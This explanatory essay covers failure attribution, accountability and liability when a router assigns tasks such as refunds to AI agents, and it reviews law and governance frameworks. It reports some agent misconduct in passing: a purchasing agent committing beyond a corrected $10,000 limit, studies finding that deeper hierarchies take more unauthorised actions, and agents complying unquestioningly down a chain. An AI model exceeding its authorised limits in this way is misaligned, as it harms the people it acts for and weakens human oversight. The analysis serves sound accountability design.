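A rerun can differ from the original run if the saved state it starts from is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test system in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. When they saved that too, every copy matched the original.

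The final outcomes were the same in every case, so it isn't clear how often such differences would change a verdict. Still, checking that reruns agree isn't enough, so the company should also continue some unfinished runs from a saved copy and compare them with what actually happened.

Rerunning the same agent with the same faulty input can also repeat the fault. In Chen and colleagues' *OrchestraBench* experiments, agents always recovered from a tool error in a chain of calculations but never from corrupted context. Automatic retries only delayed detection of the corruption. If the billing agent and finance agent A both fail in the reruns, the instructions should be corrected and the task run again before anyone concludes that neither agent can do the work.

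#### A bad choice or bad luck

Even a convincing rerun doesn't prove that the router made a mistake. Suppose it chooses finance agent A, with an estimated success rate of 0.864, over B, at 0.80, and A fails. Reruns then show that B handles this refund better. A was still the sensible choice given the information available, and the result is a reason to update the estimates. By contrast, sending an $1,800 refund to an agent with a $500 limit was a mistake at the time. Telling these cases apart requires a record of the information available to the router when it chose.

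### What the log has to contain

The log entry for the $1,800 refund described earlier explains why the router chose an agent. A rerun needs more detail:

| What to record | Why the test needs it |
|---|---|
| All candidates, including those the filters removed | To know which other agents to try |
| Each candidate's scores, and the probability of choosing it if the choice was partly random | To judge whether the choice was sensible at the time |
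| The authority check, with the limit then in force | To separate a missing permission from a lack of skill |
| Versions of the router's policy and of each agent's model, instructions, tools and card | To rerun the same agents, not their replacements |
| The exact instructions and context handed over | To separate a bad assignment from a bad briefing |
| The state of the records before the choice | To restart from the same point |
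| The result, and who or what checked it | To know that the task really failed |

There is good evidence for recording the instructions. Chen and colleagues measured attribution on 220 failed runs, with GPT-4o searching the logs:

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | 66% | 30% |
| Without the inputs each agent received | 56% | 19% |
| Without the task description and system details | 57% | 23% |
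| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

In a further test, the researchers reran each suspected step with a correction and watched the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. Recording what each agent received helped more than these short reruns. The researchers also estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers couldn't reliably find the cause from the outputs alone.

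Collecting this information doesn't require changes to the agents. Chen and colleagues passed all requests to the language model through a small program that copied each request and response. But a router that runs on fixed rules makes no such requests, so its developer has to log its decisions separately.

### How wrong blame distorts track records

The billing agent has succeeded on 45 of 50 tasks, so its estimated success rate is 0.885. Suppose the router now sends it ten refunds above its $500 limit, and all ten are logged as its failures. Its record becomes 45 of 60 and its estimate drops to 46/62 ≈ 0.74, although it is still just as good at the work it is allowed to do.

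The router would then prefer both finance agents even for a $300 refund, and selective feedback would leave the billing agent few chances to restore its record. The log would contain no evidence against the rule that caused the misroutes, so the misrouting would continue.

Random errors in attribution do less damage than systematic ones. Suppose the billing agent causes 40 of 100 failures and three other agents cause 20 each. If attribution is right 70% of the time and its errors are spread evenly, the billing agent is blamed for 34 failures and the others for 22 each. The gap shrinks, but the order is still right. If half of the billing agent's failures are instead blamed on finance agent A, because A makes the payment, A appears to have caused 40 failures and the billing agent 20, and collecting more data won't correct that.

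A safer log separates failures by the agent, misroutes and failures of unknown cause. A failure should count fully against an agent only if the agent had the capability, the authority and adequate instructions. But the company can't drop the unknown cases. If both of finance agent A's failures had no clear cause, dropping them would turn its record of 18 successes in 20 tasks into a perfect one. A reasonable compromise is to count each unknown case as part of a failure until someone investigates it.

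A person should confirm any attribution of failure that would change which agent handles large refunds. Wang and colleagues intend DCFA to assist human analysis, not to assign accountability automatically. The records described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* separate automatically proposed attributions from those a person has signed. A router could update its estimates for high-stakes work only from signed attributions.

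## Who answers for a routed task that goes wrong?

What caused a wrong refund and who has to answer for it are separate questions. Answering for a failure means explaining it, putting it right and bearing the cost. An agent can cause a failure but can't answer for it, because it has no money of its own and nobody can sue it. A company may have to answer for a failure without ever learning the exact cause, because automatic attribution still identifies the wrong step more often than the right one.

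### One refund, six parties

Suppose the customer who is owed $1,800 has closed the card they paid with and asks for the money in a new bank account. Their message also mentions an old joint account. The routing policy sends every refund between $500 and $5,000 to a finance agent, so the router picks finance agent A. This is a misroute. A can make payments but can't check who owns a bank account, so the request should have gone to the human manager. A picks the old account, an approver on the payments team clicks "approve" after a few seconds, and the customer's former partner spends the money.

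| Party | What they controlled | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The wording of the request | Nothing about the router or the agents |
| Company's managers | Whether to use agents, and how many refunds each approver handles | That approvers had only seconds per case |
| Author of the routing policy | Which refunds go to which agent | What A's description said |
| Owner of finance agent A | A's tools, instructions and description | That A can't check who owns an account |
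| Model provider | The general behaviour of the model | Nothing about this company's refunds |
| Approver | A yes or no on each payment | The customer's name and the amount, but not the account |

Any one of several corrections would have saved the refund. The policy's author could have added a rule for new bank accounts, A's owner could have listed the gap in A's description, and the model could have asked which account the customer meant. Someone looking for the cause might reasonably stop at any of these omissions.

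The customer's position is simpler. They chose the company, not the agent, and could not see or influence the routing. The company still owes them $1,800, whichever of its people or programs made the mistake. It is harder to say who answers to the company for the mistake.

A's owner has the most to explain because they knew about the gap and could have closed it. The policy's author has a fair excuse if A's description left out the gap, but a weaker one if they never asked how A chooses an account. The model provider has little to answer for unless it sold the model as suitable for this kind of check. The managers answer for the approver's workload because only they could change it.

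### Why responsibility thins out

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that no single one seems responsible for the result. Thompson judged each official separately, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone equally. In Thompson's view, officials are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

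A routed system gives many people an excuse when a task goes wrong, because the people who know an agent's limits aren't the ones who assign its work. An agent's owner knows what it can't do but doesn't choose its tasks. Whoever writes the routing policy makes that choice, relying on other people's descriptions of the agents.

People may also check less carefully when they know others are checking. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 60% of wrong payments, so 40% get through. If three reviewers share the job and each catches only 20% because they rely on the others, about 51% get through (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), assuming they miss errors independently. Adding two reviewers has let more wrong payments through, and each of the three can blame the other two.

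Tomašev and colleagues expect similar problems between agents and borrow two ideas from research on human organisations. One is the authority gradient, a gap in rank or experience that hinders communication. The term comes from aviation, where a junior crew member may not dare to correct a captain. The senior person may also overestimate what the junior one knows and leave out important details. Likewise, a strong orchestrator might give a weaker agent a task that is too hard for it, and the weaker agent might not object, since language models tend to comply.

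A zone of indifference is the range of instructions that someone carries out without question. A current language model's zone covers roughly everything its safety training and system instructions don't forbid. Paying a refund into an account the customer has mentioned is well inside this zone. In a long chain, a small misunderstanding can therefore pass from agent to agent, each acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is too ambiguous to carry out, and to question it or ask a person.

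This is an argument by analogy, and there is little direct evidence for it. Xu and colleagues found that deeper hierarchies took more unauthorised actions, which fits the argument, but they didn't test whether either mechanism was the cause.

### Can an approver with 18 seconds be in control?

Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to delegation chains merely to absorb liability.

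The approver in the refund example could easily end up in this position. Suppose they handle 200 refunds an hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each, while a careful review takes four minutes. In that time they can read a name and an amount, but they can't find the customer's message and compare account numbers. More time alone wouldn't help, because the approval screen doesn't show the account. To have real control, the approver needs the relevant information, enough time and skill to use it, and the power to stop a payment without being penalised for falling behind.

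A company can measure how much of the problem comes from the workload. Reid and colleagues suggest taking ample time to work out the right decisions on past cases, then comparing them with what reviewers catch at their normal pace. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 wrong refunds when they have four minutes per refund, but only five of those 60 at their normal pace of 18 seconds. Of the 95 errors they miss, 55 are due to the workload, and the managers who set the pace should answer for those. The approver might still have to answer for missing an error that was obvious on the screen, such as a refund of $18,000 instead of $1,800.

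Tomašev and colleagues propose making important approvals take some extra effort, an idea they call cognitive friction. For a payment to a new account, the approver might have to type the account number and say where it came from. Routine payments should go through without this step, so that approvers don't start to ignore it.

To keep approvers' skills from fading, Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could do. For example, a router could send a small share of refunds to the payments team to handle from start to finish.

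### Who governs the agents

Whether the company can pass on any of the loss depends on who governs the agents involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings, which they call "governance tiers": one organisation governs every agent, several organisations follow agreed rules, or agents meet on open networks with no common authority. These tiers describe who sets the rules for the agents. They are separate from authority tiers, which describe what an agent may do, so an agent with a $5,000 limit could work in any of the three settings.

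#### One organisation

If the company runs every agent, it can inspect all the logs and decide for itself who answers. It can still fail to connect an agent to a responsible person, for example when several agents share one account or when an agent serves several people without recording whose task it was doing. According to Reid and colleagues, existing identity standards can close these gaps.

Reid and colleagues also recommend assigning accountability in advance to roles such as system owner or approver, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive step afterwards.

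#### Several organisations under agreed rules

Suppose finance agent A belongs to an outside supplier, and both firms take part in a marketplace with common rules. Each firm has only its own part of the record. Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system and a shared log that reveals tampering, with each firm signing the record of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the firm to its account of an action, though it doesn't prove that the account is accurate.

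In one example, a buyer authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the buyer corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a deal above the new limit. The buyer's own system caused the error, but another company is now relying on the deal. In practice, the buyer's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period in the marketplace's rules would have given the buyer time to cancel.

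#### Open networks

On an open network, the router might find a refund agent in a public directory without ever identifying who runs it. There may be no contract to enforce and no one to settle a dispute. Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile and limiting what the company's own agents can do.

The customer has the same claim against the company in every setting, because the company owed them the money before any agent was involved. The company's chance of recovering the loss from someone else depends on the setting, and on an open network the company should plan to bear the whole loss.

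### The law in December 2026

#### A chatbot's promise

The best-known decision on a company's liability for its chatbot is Moffatt v. Air Canada, from the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia in 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. According to another page on the website, they couldn't, and Air Canada refused to pay.

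Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal described this as treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

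The decision supports the view that a company can't tell customers to seek compensation from its software. But it comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned one company and one chatbot, so the tribunal didn't have to divide responsibility among suppliers.

#### Deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will impose duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, if the system counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists these duties. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support.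 The article doesn't mention the time these people need for each case, although "support" arguably includes it.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Most systems in use before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

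An ordinary refund agent may never be covered. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement among the uses in Annex III, and refunds do not obviously match any of them. Other routed work could be covered. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot for general employee questions with systems that rank job applicants, route insurance claims or assess creditworthiness. It advises companies to record why they consider a system high-risk or not.

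The Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They generally require providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The customer would therefore know that an AI system had answered, but not necessarily which agents had handled the refund.

#### Defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, so someone harmed by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Courts can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, when technical complexity makes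 proof excessively difficult. Both rules would help someone harmed by a task that passed through a long chain of agents.

The directive wouldn't help with the refund because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. The customer could have a claim if a defective agent destroyed their family photographs, but not for the missing $1,800.

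#### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Unlike the EU rules, it addresses agents directly. It advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, divide responsibilities clearly among their own teams and outside suppliers, and decide which actions need a person's approval. The framework is voluntary and doesn't create a right to compensation.

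#### What the rules leave open

Suppose the company's router sends the refund to a supplier's agent, which picks a third firm's agent to make the payment, and that agent pays the wrong person. Moffatt suggests that the customer can claim from the company. None of these texts determines how the three firms should divide the loss, or whether choosing the third firm's agent counts as the supplier's decision if no person at the supplier made it.

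Article 25 is the closest the AI Act comes to addressing who answers for a routed task. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical help they will exchange. The July amendment added fines for breaking this rule. But such an agreement suits suppliers the provider knows in advance, not an agent that another agent selects during a task.

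The technical protocols didn't fill the gap either when Tomašev and colleagues reviewed them in early 2026. The Model Context Protocol made no provision for liability, and the Agent2Agent protocol gave agents no structured way to agree on it before starting work.

### Settling responsibility in advance

A company can decide who will answer for a failure before one happens. It can name an owner for each role, who has to explain the failure, and leave responsibility with the delegator, who has to pay for it. Digital credentials provide evidence for both assignments.

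#### A named owner for every role

Reid and colleagues recommend linking each agent's identity to a named person who oversees its configuration and behaviour. The rule takes little effort to apply, and it works even when nobody can find a decisive error. The router needs an owner too. Otherwise, when a task is misrouted, neither the owner of the agent that got it nor the owner of the agent that should have had it is responsible.

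The objection to this rule is that naming an owner doesn't give that person control. The IAPP reports that companies asked to document human oversight often point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. An owner who is responsible for 40 agents but can't change their permissions is another moral crumple zone, only higher in the hierarchy. The rule means little unless the owner can see the agent's results, change its permissions and stop it.

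#### Responsibility that stays with the delegator

Ibrahim and Li model delegation between agents on contract law, which distinguishes three parties. The delegator assigns a duty, the delegate performs it, and the obligee is entitled to the result. In the refund example, the company is the delegator, finance agent A is the delegate and the customer is the obligee. Under contract law, delegating a duty doesn't normally release the delegator from it unless the obligee agrees.

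Tomašev and colleagues apply the same idea to chains of delegation. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A can hold B liable for C's mistake, and B can then claim from C. The customer has to deal with only one party and doesn't need to know that the others exist.

However, each claim recovers only what the next party is able and obliged to pay. If the supplier's contract limits its liability to $500, the company bears the other $1,300. In a long chain, the original user also can't realistically check the distant agents whose work they depend on. Tomašev and colleagues call the result an accountability vacuum.

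One proposal is to set "liability firebreaks" at certain points in the chain of agents. At each one, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. Since agents have no assets, the firm behind the agent would have to accept the liability.

Full liability could cost many firms too much. Suppose 1% of $1,800 refunds go to the wrong person and nobody recovers the money. The firm then loses an average of $18 per refund. If it charges $2 per refund, it loses money when more than one refund in 900 goes wrong, even before its other costs. If the firm doesn't accept liability, its agent has to stop and ask each time, which sends the decision back to an approver who has 18 seconds to make it. A firebreak therefore works best where errors are rare or the amount at stake is small. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a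 signed spending mandate could help by capping the possible loss.

#### Verifiable identity and delegation

Credentials are meant to prevent an owner from denying that an agent was theirs or that they had authorised it. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, published a design in October that gives each agent a cryptographic identity and binds it to a human owner. The owner signs a credential stating what the agent may do and for how long. Agent a may take action p for owner u at time t only if all of the following hold:

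- (u, a) ∈ Own, meaning that u is the registered owner of a;
- (u, a, p, t₁, t₂) ∈ Del, meaning that u has delegated p to a from t₁ to t₂;
- t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂;
- u has not revoked the delegation.

Ramil and colleagues give the example of Alice, who allows an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two dates. She can withdraw the permission early, but an action already under way might go through before the withdrawal takes effect. They would therefore delay large actions for longer than the system takes to record a withdrawal.

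Ramil and colleagues also want to detect an owner who secretly replaces the agent's model. The agent's record contains a digital fingerprint of the original model, but outsiders can't inspect the model that is running, so the system monitors the agent for changes in behaviour, such as slower responses or more refusals. The researchers acknowledge that the system would miss a replacement whose behaviour stays within the allowed range on every measure.

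Credentials also prove that someone authorised an action, but not that the action was right. The misrouted refund would pass all four checks if finance agent A had a registered owner and current permission to pay refunds of that size. Unless the router has its own identity and signs its choices, investigators could trace the refund through the credentials to A's owner, but not to the author of the routing policy.
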